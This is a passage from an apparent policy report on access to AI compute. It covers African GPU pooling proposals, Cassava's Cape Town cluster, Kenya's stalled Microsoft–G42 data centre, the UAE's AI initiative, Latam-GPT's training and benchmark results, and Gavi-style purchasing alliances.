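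The $60 billion is a fundraising target. The declaration did not divide it into shares or record promises from particular governments, companies or foundations, so calling the sum pledged is misleading. No public tally of commitments or spending seems to exist. The fund is therefore too uncertain to rely on when planning a cluster. Political interest has not faded, however. *Why African presidents are now racing on AI infrastructure* (Ndege, 2026) describes AI as a central topic when African leaders met in Nairobi in May 2026.

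EuroHPC has 36 member countries and a budget of about €8 billion for 2021 to 2027. Manouan and colleagues calculate that an African equivalent would cost roughly $10 billion, or 17% of the fund. The comparison assumes that Africa needs a programme as expensive as Europe's. Spending that much would be hard to justify while African researchers have only a few dozen public GPUs and operators of existing data centres report idle racks.

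A much smaller sum than the $60 billion fund would make a difference. The 285 GPUs implied by Gitau's index would cost about $12 million, a five-thousandth of the fund, at the H100 price that Malagon and colleagues used plus 30% for other equipment. Staff, buildings and electricity would add to this, and at realistic levels of use Africa would need several times as many chips. Even so, four or five governments could afford to start before the full $60 billion is raised.

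The council could be useful even without a fund. A pool needs common rules on who may apply, how to count hours on different chips, and which data may cross a border. Smart Africa is a natural place to negotiate these rules because its member governments already work together on digital policy, though the negotiations would be slow.

One of the largest concrete offers of compute to Africans relies on machines in Europe. In February 2026 a UNDP programme and Cineca, an Italian supercomputing consortium, announced 1.5 million GPU-hours for 130 African innovators, according to UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026). The five machines in the tracker's table would take more than five years to supply that many GPU-hours.

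### Using a cluster in another country

If Nigeria's proposal goes ahead, a researcher in Nairobi who wants to use GPUs in Lagos would face three obstacles that have little to do with the number of chips.

The first problem is how to pay. Manouan and colleagues describe this problem for the global cloud companies, which usually require an international bank card. Only about 4% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had a credit card in 2021, according to World Bank data they cite. Many more use mobile money, which lets people hold and send money by phone without a bank account, but hardly any cloud companies accept it. ST Digital, a pan-African company, does. A Lagos data centre that copied the global companies' billing system would shut out the same people, and one that took mobile money would still need a way to receive it from accounts in other countries, such as Kenya. Universities can pay by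 bank transfer, so the obstacle is greatest for students, start-ups and independent developers.

Exchange rates are a problem even for users who can pay. Global cloud companies charge in dollars, and an African data centre that bought its GPUs in dollars has reason to do the same. Suppose a Nigerian laboratory has a grant in naira that would buy 3,000 GPU-hours today. If the naira loses a third of its value against the dollar before the work begins, the grant will buy only 2,000 hours, too few to finish a training run planned for 3,000. Charging in the host country's currency would protect local users, but foreign users would still be exposed to changes in the exchange rate between that currency and their own. Conversion fees add to the cost.

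Governments could avoid both problems by trading GPU-hours instead of money. If Kenyan researchers used 1,000 H100-hours in Nigeria, Nigeria would earn a credit for 1,000 hours in Kenya, and the members would settle any imbalance once a year. Users would pay nothing, or pay their own government in their own currency. But a country without machines would have no hours to trade. It would have to contribute cash, data or staff, and the members would have to agree on what those are worth in GPU-hours. By the tracker's count, three of the four countries in Nigeria's plan could be in this position.

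National data laws are harder to get around. Some African countries require organisations to store and process certain data within their borders. If the researcher in Nairobi wanted to train a model on patient records, sending them to Lagos could break Kenyan rules, even if the cluster was secure. Public text, such as newspapers or Wikipedia, doesn't raise this problem.

The African Union has been trying to harmonise these laws. Its data policy framework encourages data to flow across borders, and the Malabo Convention of 2014 sets common principles for protecting personal data. But the convention needed 15 ratifications and took nine years to get them. Rwanda and Senegal were among those first 15, but Nigeria and Kenya were not. Manouan and colleagues attribute the delay to governments' view of data as a matter of national sovereignty and to differences in their readiness for digital services.

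Even when the law allows a transfer, the data may leave the continent on the way. Nearly half of the internet traffic between African countries passes through exchange points on other continents, according to research that Manouan and colleagues cite. A file sent from Nairobi to Lagos might travel through Europe. That detour adds another point of failure, and a regulator may object to it.

Distributed training could avoid some of the legal problems of moving data across borders. With DiLoCo, each country could train on its own records at home and send only the changes to the model's parameters. This is harder to engineer, and it does not remove the legal risk entirely, because parameter changes can reveal something about the training data. Regulators would have to decide whether sending these changes counts as exporting the data.

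Nigeria is also pursuing a policy that could undermine its plans to pool compute. In September 2026 the head of its information technology agency, Kashifu Abdullahi, said the country wanted to turn its data-sovereignty requirements into opportunities for private investors, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Links Data Sovereignty, Ai to Fresh Digital Infrastructure Investment* (2026). The logic is that if data must stay in Nigeria, data centres there can count on customers. If every country in the region did the same, each would have its own captive market, and the shared clusters would be left with only the data these requirements didn't cover.

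Abdullahi knows the case for the opposite approach. In April he spoke on a panel in Morocco about whether Africa should build regional clouds or stay fragmented, which TechCabal covered under the headline *Africa can’t build 54 clouds, and importing one won’t fix it* (2026). His agency also oversees NCAIR, whose director proposed the GPU pool six months later. Nigeria could reconcile the two policies by treating a data centre in Kigali, Dakar or Nairobi as domestic for research purposes, provided the host did the same. Such an agreement would cost almost nothing and would show more commitment than another conference.

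## Compute supplied by companies and Gulf states in Africa

The pan-African company Cassava Technologies has installed nearly 2,000 GPUs in Cape Town without a treaty or continental fund. These GPUs have about 60 times the computing power of the five public machines in the Africa Compute Tracker's table. Other companies are also building in Africa, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has announced $1 billion for AI projects there. If such suppliers will sell enough compute to anyone who can pay, African governments have less reason to pool their own.

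### Cassava's plan and its Cape Town machine

Strive Masiyiwa, a Zimbabwean telecommunications billionaire, founded Cassava. In March 2025 he announced its first "AI factory", Nvidia's term for a data centre built for AI. The company planned to start with 3,000 GPUs in South Africa and continue in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria, at a cost of up to $720 million, according to TechCentral. That November, Masiyiwa told a conference in Cape Town that he had asked Nvidia for 12,000 GPUs and that they were "being distributed across five sites", according to the South African technology news site ITWeb (2025). He also said Nvidia had told him that only 80 of its GPUs were in Africa. The tracker's five public machines alone contain about 150, though many are old.

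Six months later the plan was less definite. Ziaad Suleman, who runs Cassava's South African business, told ITWeb that 12,000 to 13,000 GPUs was an "aspiration" and that the rollout would depend on demand, investment and capacity.

The best evidence of what Cassava has installed is the June 2026 TOP500 ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, which placed the Cape Town machine 36th. The entry lists 285,696 processor cores. An eight-GPU server of this type counts as 1,152 cores, so the machine has 248 servers and 1,984 GPUs. That is two-thirds of the number planned for South Africa and a sixth of the 12,000. The chips are H200s, which calculate as fast as H100s but have more memory. They could finish the 100-billion-parameter training run in about 131 days if they did nothing else.

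Cassava's next site is in Egypt, where it and Vodafone Egypt launched a service in September 2026 that sells GPU time to government bodies and businesses, according to *Vodafone Egypt and Cassava Launch Egypt's First AI Factory* (Whitehead, 2026). Cassava also wants a 20-megawatt site in Johannesburg before it expands further. Its planned sites in Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria have not yet opened.

Cassava needs more money to continue. It is seeking up to $1 billion from investors in the Middle East and the United States, mostly for GPUs, according to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources and relayed in *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI* (Popa, 2026). The talks may not lead to a deal. Bloomberg also reported that the Cape Town site was already running at full capacity. If so, demand in Africa is stronger than the idle racks and India's unused GPUs would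 suggest. But "full" may mean that customers have booked every GPU, not that they are using them all, and it is unclear how many of those customers are African.

### Prices and customers

Cassava does not seem to publish a price per GPU-hour, but its budget allows a rough estimate of its costs. If the $720 million was meant to cover 12,000 GPUs, each one costs $60,000, including its share of the building and network. Spread over five years at 70% utilisation, that comes to just under $2 per GPU-hour, before electricity, staff and interest. At 20% utilisation, it would be nearly $7. At the higher rate of use, Cassava could therefore charge far less than the African price of $13.55 quoted in May and still make a profit. Whether it charges less depends on competition, because a company whose machines are full has little reason to cut prices.

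AGH Cloud, a Nigerian service, provides some competition. It rented locally hosted GPUs to a project on gender bias in African-language datasets. According to AfricaNewsAnalysis' *How a former Nvidia employee is ensuring Africa has access to AI* (2026), the project's team had faced queues of several weeks at the global cloud companies, and reported paying about 30% less than the alternatives it had considered. AGH Cloud's founder, Alex Tsado, co-wrote the estimates of Africa's unmet demand for compute discussed earlier, and now sells compute to meet that demand.

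In August 2026 the Johannesburg company Stratos Lab and three partners began installing just over 400 of Nvidia's newer B300 GPUs in South Africa. They advertise 7.2 exaFLOPS (7.2×10^18 operations a second) without stating the precision, but the figure matches Nvidia's highest 4-bit rating. At the 16-bit precision used for the comparisons above, the cluster is equivalent to about 900 H100s, a little under half of Cassava's machine. tech.africa's *400 NVIDIA GPUs to power a South African AI cloud* (2026) suggests that a better test than speed is how much of the capacity African customers buy and how much the owners resell abroad.

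Cassava said from the start that it wanted university researchers and start-ups as customers. Its clearest arrangement for users who could not pay commercial rates is with the Rockefeller Foundation (2025), and gives several of the foundation's grantees, working in eight African countries, access to Cassava's compute. There is no public sign of a fixed number of hours for these grantees, or of a quota for universities or governments. Other services on the site are more commercial. TelecomTV's *Cassava gives its AI factories a local flavour* mentions a system that helps mobile operators run their networks. Since October 2026 Cassava has also been adding Nvidia's open Nemotron models, which it hosts locally and rents out, so a customer in Harare can use an open-weight model without finding a GPU to run it on.

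### Serving several countries by contract

A company can supply compute across borders because it needs only a contract with each customer. A laboratory in Lusaka that rents GPUs in Cape Town agrees to Cassava's terms and sends its data over a network of 116,000 kilometres of fibre across Africa, which Cassava largely owns. The Zambian and South African governments do not have to negotiate who may apply or how to settle accounts.

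Cassava finds a local partner in countries where it lacks customers or a site. It signed a memorandum with Mauritius Telecom in November 2026 to widen access to AI computing and education, according to XOL Africa's *Cassava Technologies, Mauritius Telecom partner to expand AI infrastructure and education* (2026). A national telecoms company already has licences, support staff and a way to bill people in local currency, so it can solve some of the payment problems that a shared public cluster would face.

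Cassava must still comply with national data laws. If Nigeria requires certain records to stay in the country, Cassava can store them only at a site it builds or rents there. Five national sites would satisfy more regulators than one regional site, but each would need enough local work for its machines. Cassava can send jobs without such restrictions to whichever site is free, which makes the pool more efficient.

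Unlike a coalition, this arrangement gives users no say. Cassava decides where to build next and whom to serve first, and it can change its plans, as it has in Kenya and Nigeria. Its executives recognise part of the problem. Suleman said in November that Africa had the networks, machines and policies but no mechanism to connect and ring-fence them for collective benefit (Tredger, 2026, *Infrastructure fundamental for Africa to realise AI ambitions*).

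### Kenya's talks with Microsoft and G42

In May 2024, during a state visit to Washington, Kenya's President William Ruto announced plans for a data centre at Olkaria, in the Rift Valley. Microsoft and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company in which Microsoft has invested $1.5 billion, would put $1 billion into the centre and run it on geothermal power. It would host a new East African region of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and open in about two years. By May 2026 the developers had not begun construction.

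Ruto blames a shortage of electricity. In late April 2026 he said he had learned that the data centre needed 1,000 megawatts when Kenya had about 3,000, and that Kenya would have to "shut off power for half the country" to switch it on. Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) points out that he was using the example to promote a $38 billion investment plan in the run-up to an election.

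His figure of 1,000 megawatts is too high for a $1 billion data centre. Cassava's Boyd Chislett says that 40,000 GPUs need a little over 100 megawatts. At that rate, 1,000 megawatts would run nearly 400,000 GPUs, which would cost about $24 billion at $60,000 each. One billion dollars would buy about 17,000 GPUs, which need about 42 megawatts, or 1.4% of Kenya's capacity. Ordinary cloud servers cost less per megawatt, so the first phase might have used more than 42 megawatts, but still far less than a third of the national supply. The 1,000 megawatts was probably for a much larger campus that the partners hoped to build later.

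Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026) gives a more convincing explanation. People familiar with the talks said that Microsoft and G42 had asked the Kenyan government to commit to paying for a set amount of capacity each year. The government could not provide guarantees at the level Microsoft wanted, and the talks broke down. Kenyan officials, also unnamed, told Semafor that the technology ministry had sent the Treasury a concept note seeking funding in 2025 and that the Treasury had not approved it. The two accounts are consistent, because such a guarantee is a public liability that a finance ministry would have to accept.

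According to Bloomberg, the dispute was about the size of the guarantee, and neither side has published the amount. Some later reports state that Kenya rejected the terms, which is too strong if it suggests a refusal on principle.

Such a guarantee makes the government pay for capacity whether or not anyone uses it. Suppose it promises to buy 10 million GPU-hours a year at $5 each. If public bodies use only 3 million, the government still pays $50 million, or nearly $17 for each hour used. Kenya's caution was therefore understandable, but so was Microsoft's request, because a builder without committed customers risks owning an idle data centre. India's government has accepted a similar risk with its five-year purchase of GPU time, but it has a much larger budget.

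Kenya was also being asked to underwrite a site that would serve its neighbours. Several East African governments could have split the guarantee, each promising to buy what it expected to use. Projects of this size may therefore need a coalition of buyers to get built, even when a private company owns everything.

The project has stalled but has not been formally cancelled. PC Gamer's *We would need to shut off power for half the country* quotes John Tanui, a senior official at Kenya's information ministry, as saying that the plans were "not failed or withdrawn" but that their scale needed "some structuring". Bloomberg's sources thought the partners might scale the project back. In September Microsoft put Angela Nganga, a specialist in government relations, in charge of its East African business. *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026) called the data centre the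 company's most stalled African project. A month later Microsoft was reportedly closing its engineering operations in Nairobi, a separate decision that does not suggest expansion.

Smaller sites face fewer of these difficulties, and experts quoted in allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026) draw the same conclusion from Olkaria. Airtel's subsidiary Nxtra has been building a 44-megawatt data centre at Tatu City, near Nairobi, which it planned to complete in 2026.

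### The UAE's $1 billion

The largest Gulf offer to African governments is the UAE's "AI for Development" initiative, which Abu Dhabi's crown prince announced at the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025. A minister said it would include "access to AI computing power", expertise and partnerships, according to EnterpriseAM. Shikoh Gitau's estimate of Africa's needs implies 285 GPUs, which would cost $17.1 million at $60,000 each, less than 2% of the initiative's funding.

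The money has a commercial purpose. The Abu Dhabi Exports Office (ADEX), which runs the initiative with the UAE's aid agency, finances and guarantees foreign importers' purchases of Emirati products and services. If ADEX follows its usual practice, an African ministry could borrow to buy cloud services from an Emirati company but not to buy the same service from Cassava. Global Trade Alert's *United Arab Emirates* (2025), an entry in a database of trade policies, classes the initiative as an export incentive that supports Emirati entities. In a sponsored article, The National's *Adex leads joint UAE Africa initiative leveraging AI to advance development* (2025), the head of the fund that owns ADEX similarly speaks of linking Emirati expertise with global markets. Export finance can still pay for useful machines, but the borrower should compare the whole package, including the interest, with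 what it could buy elsewhere.

No public figure seems to exist for money paid out or GPU-hours supplied. CNN Business Arabic reported on 18 November 2026 that ADEX had held an event in Abu Dhabi, a year after the announcement, to present the initiative and its five target sectors. Digital infrastructure is one of the five, so compute projects will compete for funds with schools, farms, hospitals and energy projects. The sum is still an ambition, like the $60 billion Africa AI Fund, but unlike that fund it is backed by a government with the means to pay it.

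Gulf investors also reach Africa through companies. One has a data-centre venture with the mobile operator MTN, with sites planned in South Africa and Nigeria, and others are talking to Cassava. Popa suggests the investors may want to spread their risks after data centres in the Gulf became targets during the conflict involving the United States, Israel and Iran. The same danger weakens the case for serving Africa and Asia remotely from data centres in the Gulf, a proposal that the Middle East Institute's *Why US should build data centers Dubai and Riyadh* supports. An African hospital that relied on a server in Abu Dhabi would be exposed to a war its country had no part in, and to the conditions on which Washington licenses chips to the Gulf.

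### Who controls the machines

Private supply, such as Cassava's service or the Olkaria plan, can replace a coalition for users who only need GPU-hours and can pay for them. It is much less useful to a government that wants control, because the government would have more control over machines it bought itself.

| | Cassava in Cape Town | Microsoft and G42 in Kenya, as planned | A government's own machines |
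|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Cassava | The companies and their partners | The government |
| Law over the data | South African | Kenyan and American | The host country's |
| Who could stop service | Cassava | Microsoft | The government |
| Who sets the price | Cassava | The companies, by contract with Kenya | The government |

Microsoft is subject to the American CLOUD Act, but Cassava does not become subject to it merely because Google and Nvidia own shares in the company. A Kenyan university that rents compute from Cassava in Cape Town may therefore avoid American jurisdiction, though it comes under South Africa's.

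Host governments have some power over any supplier because data centres need permits and electricity, but customers in other countries have no such power. The University of Cape Town's *The wheeling and dealing behind South Africa’s AI factories* describes how Africa Data Centres, a Cassava subsidiary, added four generators in 2021 that took a site past the threshold for environmental authorisation. The company then applied to legalise them retroactively, so the rule did not stop the work. Awonusi (2026), in *The grid inside the grid*, fears that the electricity deals behind AI factories will create private islands of power inside public systems.

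Governments and companies can also buy their own data centres. In May 2026 the Kenyan company Amini, the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn and the French computer maker Bull offered them modular data centres to own and operate, according to TechTrends' *New Alliance Between Amini, Foxconn, and Bull Aims to Reshape Sovereign AI* (2026). The buyer would decide who used the machines and at what price, but would bear the cost if they stood idle and would still depend on foreign suppliers. GPUs already in Nairobi or Cape Town could keep working under a US export ban, but their owner might be unable to replace them.

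A group of governments could get some of that control through a contract, without owning anything. Reserving 285 GPUs would take 14% of the Cape Town machine. The contract could fix the price for several years, let the governments choose the users, and require notice before Cassava ended the service. The site is reportedly full, so the governments would probably have to wait for the next one, but a firm order would help Cassava finance it.

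## Latam-GPT and shared computing in Latin America

Latin American institutions jointly built a language model, Latam-GPT, on rented machines, and Chile launched it in February 2026. The partners started with a model Meta had trained and continued training it on text from their own region, which took far less compute than training a new model. They still have no shared cluster.

### How the partners made the model

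Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) leads Latam-GPT. The official model card, copied on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, credits more than 75 partner institutions, while TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026) gives about 60 from 15 countries. The training text covers 20 countries, whose governments did not necessarily all join the project.

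Universities, libraries, foundations and public bodies contributed data to Latam-GPT. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025) mentions court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia among the contributions. Omar Florez, who led this stage of the training, notes that web crawlers had never reached many of the partners' collections (Florez, 2026, *Latam GPT*). The partners gathered more than eight terabytes of data, but the final corpus has about 297 billion tokens, or roughly 1.2 terabytes of plain text, so filtering probably removed most of the material.

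The base model is Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters that Meta released in July 2024. CENIA's team adapted it in two stages:

1. In continued pre-training, the model resumed its original task of predicting the next token, now on the regional corpus. Florez's plan has 240 billion tokens of general text, followed by 60 billion of better text and of questions with answers.
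2. In supervised fine-tuning, the team trained it on examples of instructions with good responses, so that it would answer users instead of just continuing their text.

By the formula used earlier, the first stage takes 6 × 70 billion × 300 billion, or 1.26×10^23, operations. That is about 2% of the compute Meta used to train the base model and 1/4,000 of the compute used to train Grok 4.

In the slides, Florez estimates that the run would take six days on 128 H200 GPUs and cost $360,000. Six days looks far too short, because each GPU would have to run at almost its theoretical maximum speed for 8-bit arithmetic the whole time. At the more realistic speed used in the earlier examples, the run would take 87,500 GPU-hours, or about four weeks on 128 GPUs. The cost estimate is more plausible, because $360,000 for 87,500 GPU-hours is about $4.10 per GPU-hour, a believable cloud price.

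Latam-GPT cost $550,000, most of it paid by CENIA and CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America, according to SpaceDaily's *Latam-GPT* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report. The team developed the first version on Amazon's cloud. Interesante's *Can Latin America Build Its Own ChatGPT*, which draws on the newspaper El País, puts the value of Amazon's cloud credits at $2 million. If the $550,000 excludes those credits, the total cost could be more than four times as high.

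### What CENIA has released

In February 2025 CENIA promised to launch Latam-GPT by the middle of that year (Buenos Aires Times, *LatAmGPT*, 2025). President Gabriel Boric presented the model on 10 February 2026, and the public could download the weights from 1 June, almost a year late. Companies may use the model commercially under Meta's Llama licence. The weights take up about 140 gigabytes of GPU memory, so running one copy requires at least two H100s.

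By July, the project's official Hugging Face page, *LatamGPT*, offered Latam-GPT and one other model, a small tool for estimating how predictable a text is. The page showed 891 downloads for Latam-GPT and 1,980 for the tool. These counts exclude people who use a hosted copy, but they do not suggest heavy use.

CENIA has also published two sets of test questions about the region. CHOCLO has 104,847 questions generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and Trueque has 500 that people have reviewed. When the model's weights came out, the training corpus and a technical report were still to come.

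### Test scores

CENIA released the weights without any test scores. Vladimir Araujo, a language-model researcher who knows some of the team, ran his own tests and published the results in *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn't)*. He compared Latam-GPT with Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B and with two newer, smaller open-weight models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6. All the questions were in Spanish.

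| Test | Latam-GPT 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO (regional culture) | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Trueque (regional culture) | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU-ProX (academic reasoning) | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |
| EQ-Bench (emotional reasoning) | 69.0 | 75.4 | 78.1 | 77.7 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 51.2 | 50.4 | discarded | 52.0 |

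Gemma scored below chance on HeadQA, almost certainly because of a fault in the test, so Araujo discarded that score. He ran nearly every test only once, and another AI model judged the answers on the two cultural tests.

He credits the regional corpus with Latam-GPT's lead on CHOCLO, but I think he overstates its effect. Llama already beat Gemma by 6.3 points and Qwen by 10.5 without any of the regional training, and the adaptation added only 1.9 points. The test is large enough that this gain is unlikely to be luck, but it is small for 297 billion tokens. The gain on Trueque is 13 more correct answers out of 500, which could easily be chance, and Gemma wins there by a wide margin.

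The losses are larger. Araujo's main suspect is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new material. Florez's team knew of this risk. One of his slides shows accuracy on the MMLU test falling from 73% to 63%, and others show attempts to limit the damage by mixing science text back in and changing the parameters more gently. It isn't clear how closely those runs match the released model. Meta's fine-tuning may also be better than CENIA's, which would account for part of the gap. Separating the two causes would require testing the original base model and CENIA's model before its fine-tuning, but CENIA has not released that version of its model.

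Nobody seems to have published a comparison of Latam-GPT with current closed frontier models, and the nearest evidence is indirect. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026) tested models on cultural questions about Latin America and Spain. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, got 81.5% of the Latin American questions right in Spanish and 88% of those about Spain. The question sets differ, but the result fits the complaint that global models know less about Latin America. PatagonIA, a model specialised in Chilean Spanish, did not outperform GPT-4.1-mini in the same study. Given how far Latam-GPT trails Gemma on reasoning, it is almost certainly much further behind the frontier models of late 2026.

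### What the members have besides the model

The two question sets are useful to anyone who builds or buys AI for the region. A ministry could use them to compare commercial models before signing a contract, and a foreign developer could use them to find gaps in its model. The corpus could be even more valuable once other developers can train on it.

The project has also given people experience that is hard to get in Latin America. Training a 70-billion-parameter model means splitting it across many GPUs, keeping them busy and choosing the mix of data. Access Partnership's *Launch of the first open large language model for Latin America* reports that 200 specialists were involved in the project, though probably only a small share of them worked on the training itself. Some may leave the region. The 2025 Latin American AI Index, which CENIA compiles with CEPAL, the UN's regional economic commission,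 found that Latin America's loss of AI talent had accelerated since 2022.

The first training run left the project with no machines, because Amazon owned them. CENIA intends to train later versions at the University of Tarapacá in Arica, in northern Chile. WIRED's *Latam-GPT* describes a $10 million centre there with 12 servers, each containing eight H200 GPUs. Those 96 GPUs could repeat the continued pre-training in about 38 days. But in December 2026 Cooperativa's *[Audio] Congreso Futuro* (2026) still described the centre as a planned project. There are no public rules on whether partners outside Chile could apply to use it.

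Latam-GPT runs on Microsoft's Azure. In October 2026 Microsoft and CENIA signed a two-year memorandum that provides $250,000 in Azure credits until February 2027, according to TeleSemana. At $4 per GPU-hour, that would keep about 20 GPUs running for four months. Latam-GPT has therefore relied on three American companies: Meta for the base model, Amazon for training and Microsoft for running it. The partners can move the weights to another host, which limits their dependence on Microsoft, but they would need funding to do so.

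### Supercomputers and research networks

Brazil has 87.7% of the GPUs and 92% of the processing capacity in the 20 countries covered by the 2026 Latin American AI Index, according to TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026). Germany's capacity is 29 times larger than Brazil's. Chile, which leads the Latam-GPT project, has 2.1% of the region's GPUs, according to Nogales's *Chile lidera por cuarta vez el Índice Latinoamericano de IA* (2026).

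These percentages are approximate. ILIA's *Enabling factors 2025* (2025) credits Brazil with just over 121,000 teraFLOPS and more than 90% of the total, but its figures for Argentina (8,582) and Mexico (7,235) imply a share of at most 88%. Brazil has most of the capacity by either figure, and ILIA also found that more than half of the countries lacked high-performance machines altogether.

Several institutions are expanding their own computing capacity. In September 2026 the National University of Córdoba in Argentina presented Helvetios, a supercomputer that triples its capacity, according to Canal-AR's *En el marco de CARLA 2026, Argentina suma la supercomputadora Helvetios* (2026). Lenovo is supplying new machines to Chile's national supercomputing laboratory, according to MADBOXPC's *Lenovo fortalece la supercomputación del NLHPC para impulsar la investigación científica* (2026). The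 new systems in both countries will serve local scientists first.

Two regional networks could help to share such machines. RedCLARA links the national academic networks, so it can carry a dataset from one country's university to another's. SCALAC, the Advanced Computing System for Latin America and the Caribbean, brings together supercomputing centres and their specialists, and its team helped with CEPAL's *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (ILIA) 2025* (2025). Neither network appears to have a standing pool of GPU-hours to allot across borders. A researcher in Paraguay who wants to use GPUs in Córdoba would have to arrange it with the university there.

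Latin America is better placed than Africa to set up such a pool. Its academics already have the network, and its administrators meet every year at a regional conference, CARLA. Most of the countries also share a language. But they would have to persuade Brazil to contribute, since all the others together have only about 8% of the region's capacity.

### Brazil's national plan

Brazil's national AI plan, launched in 2024, budgets about R$23 billion (roughly $4 billion) through 2028, some 7,000 times the reported cost of Latam-GPT. The largest part, about R$14 billion, is for innovation in companies. The plan also calls for a supercomputer that would rank among the five most powerful in the world.

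Brazil's funding is more certain than most in the region. El Español's *Chile lidera la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2026) reports that only Brazil and Colombia have budgets to carry out their national AI strategies. But Brazil's new computing capacity is still only planned, and there is no public sign that any of it has been reserved for other countries. Foreign researchers might get access through a Brazilian collaborator, but Brazil would still choose the projects.

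Hosting Latam-GPT's next version would take little of Brazil's computing time. A machine with 1,000 H100s could complete the 87,500 GPU-hours in under four days. In return, Brazil could ask for more Portuguese text and a say in the design. Brazil has already signed the China-led WAICO agreement, so it is willing to join AI organisations with other states. However, its neighbours' access to GPUs would depend on a separate commitment.

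Some national projects move away from shared development. Uruguay's new AI centre plans to build its own specialised language models, according to Barrios's *Centro Nacional de IA busca generar “conocimiento profundo”* (2026). These could build on Latam-GPT or compete with it for the same few engineers. Canal-AR's *ILIA 2026* (2026) reports that the 2026 index recommends collaboration on data, talent and compute, though CENIA has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

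### Does a regional model fall behind too soon?

Alejandro Barros, a professor at the University of Chile, told Agence France-Presse that Latam-GPT has "no chance" against the major models because its budget is so small. Araujo objects to the timing, arguing in *Local Knowledge at a Price*, an earlier and sharper version of his evaluation, that a team that adapts an existing model inherits its limits. Llama 3.1, the model Latam-GPT adapts, was nearly two years old when Latam-GPT's weights came out, and by then Gemma 4 reasoned far better at less than half the size. A larger budget would have helped with the delay, but a coalition of dozens of institutions will probably always move more slowly than one company.

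Supporters reply that the region needs AI that includes its own language and knowledge, even if the model is not the best. Luis Chiruzzo, a professor at Uruguay's University of the Republic, accepts that competing will be difficult but told WINK News that the model lets the region start developing language technology "with its own voice". Roberto Musso, a Chilean entrepreneur, wants it for customer service because it can recognise local slang. Florez is more worried about control. He expects the owners of models to capture most of the economic gains by 2030 while everyone else pays rent, and asks who will decide which models get censored, priced out of reach or withdrawn.

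The language argument for Latam-GPT would be much stronger for Quechua or Guaraní, which commercial developers have less reason to serve, than it is for Spanish and Portuguese. Its promoters estimate that Spanish and Portuguese make up only about 4% and 2% of the data behind large models, but Gemma's scores show that a model can still work very well in Spanish. Local slang may be different, and none of Araujo's tests measures it directly. The first version of Latam-GPT is optimised only for Spanish, Portuguese and English, and its developers plan to add Indigenous languages later.

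Florez's worry about control is reasonable, and a downloaded copy of Latam-GPT does protect against withdrawal, but so does a downloaded copy of Gemma. Latam-GPT has an advantage only where it answers better or where its users need to know what text it was trained on. A court that had to explain the origin of its system's training data might value a documented regional corpus, although Meta's original training data would remain undisclosed.

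Developers can also use the same material more cheaply by letting a strong model search the regional documents before it answers, or by training a small set of extra parameters (LoRA), which Brookings says takes days instead of months. Brazilian organisations and Google similarly built on an existing model to make GAIA, a version of Gemma 3 for Brazilian Portuguese. Google DeepMind's *Introducing GAIA, a Brazilian Portuguese Gemma 3 model* explains that users can run it on their own modest hardware because it has only 4 billion parameters. A state audit court plans to test it for summarising documents.

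Araujo concludes that the data and tests will outlast the weights, and I find that persuasive. The partners spent years negotiating access to libraries and archives, and the resulting corpus will not go out of date when the next Gemma appears. They could also reuse it cheaply. By the same formula, continued pre-training of Gemma 4 31B on the whole corpus would take about 39,000 GPU-hours, or $160,000 at Florez's implied price. If that raised the model's CHOCLO score well above 31.3 without much harm to its reasoning, it would show that the corpus can improve a current model.

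## Purchasing alliances and donor-funded compute

Latam-GPT's partners relied on cloud credits from Amazon and Microsoft, which decide how much to give and when the credits expire. A purchasing alliance would instead combine its members' orders with donors' money and bargain for compute as one large customer. The main plan of this kind is a draft paper, *Building a Global Alliance for Compute Power*, from ITS Rio, the Brazilian institute whose director chaired the 2025 panel at the Internet Governance Forum. The proposed alliance is modeled on Gavi, the vaccine alliance.

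ITS Rio suggested launching the alliance at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. *Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the summit instead produced Current AI, with an initial $400 million for datasets and open-source tools and infrastructure. ITS Rio took its idea to the Internet Governance Forum in June 2025, where, according to the session plan, the discussion would feed into a prototype. There is no public sign that the alliance has formed or bought any GPU-hours.

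### How Gavi buys vaccines

In the 1990s many countries bought vaccines separately, with little bargaining power and few manufacturers to choose from. Gavi, launched in January 2000, changed this in four ways:

1. It pools demand. Gavi adds up many countries' orders, and the larger, steadier market lets it negotiate lower prices and attracts new manufacturers.
2. It collects donors' money in five-year cycles. Governments, foundations and companies pledge for several years at a time. A sister body, IFFIm, sells bonds backed by governments' long-term pledges, so Gavi can spend the money before the donors have paid it.
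3. It commits to future purchases. A manufacturer that knows it will have a buyer can afford to expand production.
4. It asks countries for co-payments. Their share of the cost rises as their economies grow, until they pay for everything themselves.

Fabro Steibel of ITS Rio told a forum that he wanted a "Gavi for AI" because compute, like vaccines, is in limited supply (Digital Watch, *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI*, 2025). He said Gavi accounts for more than a third of the vaccines bought in the world each year. He described it as having one group to raise money and account for it, another to specify what to buy, and a third to decide who gets it.

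### Where compute differs from vaccines

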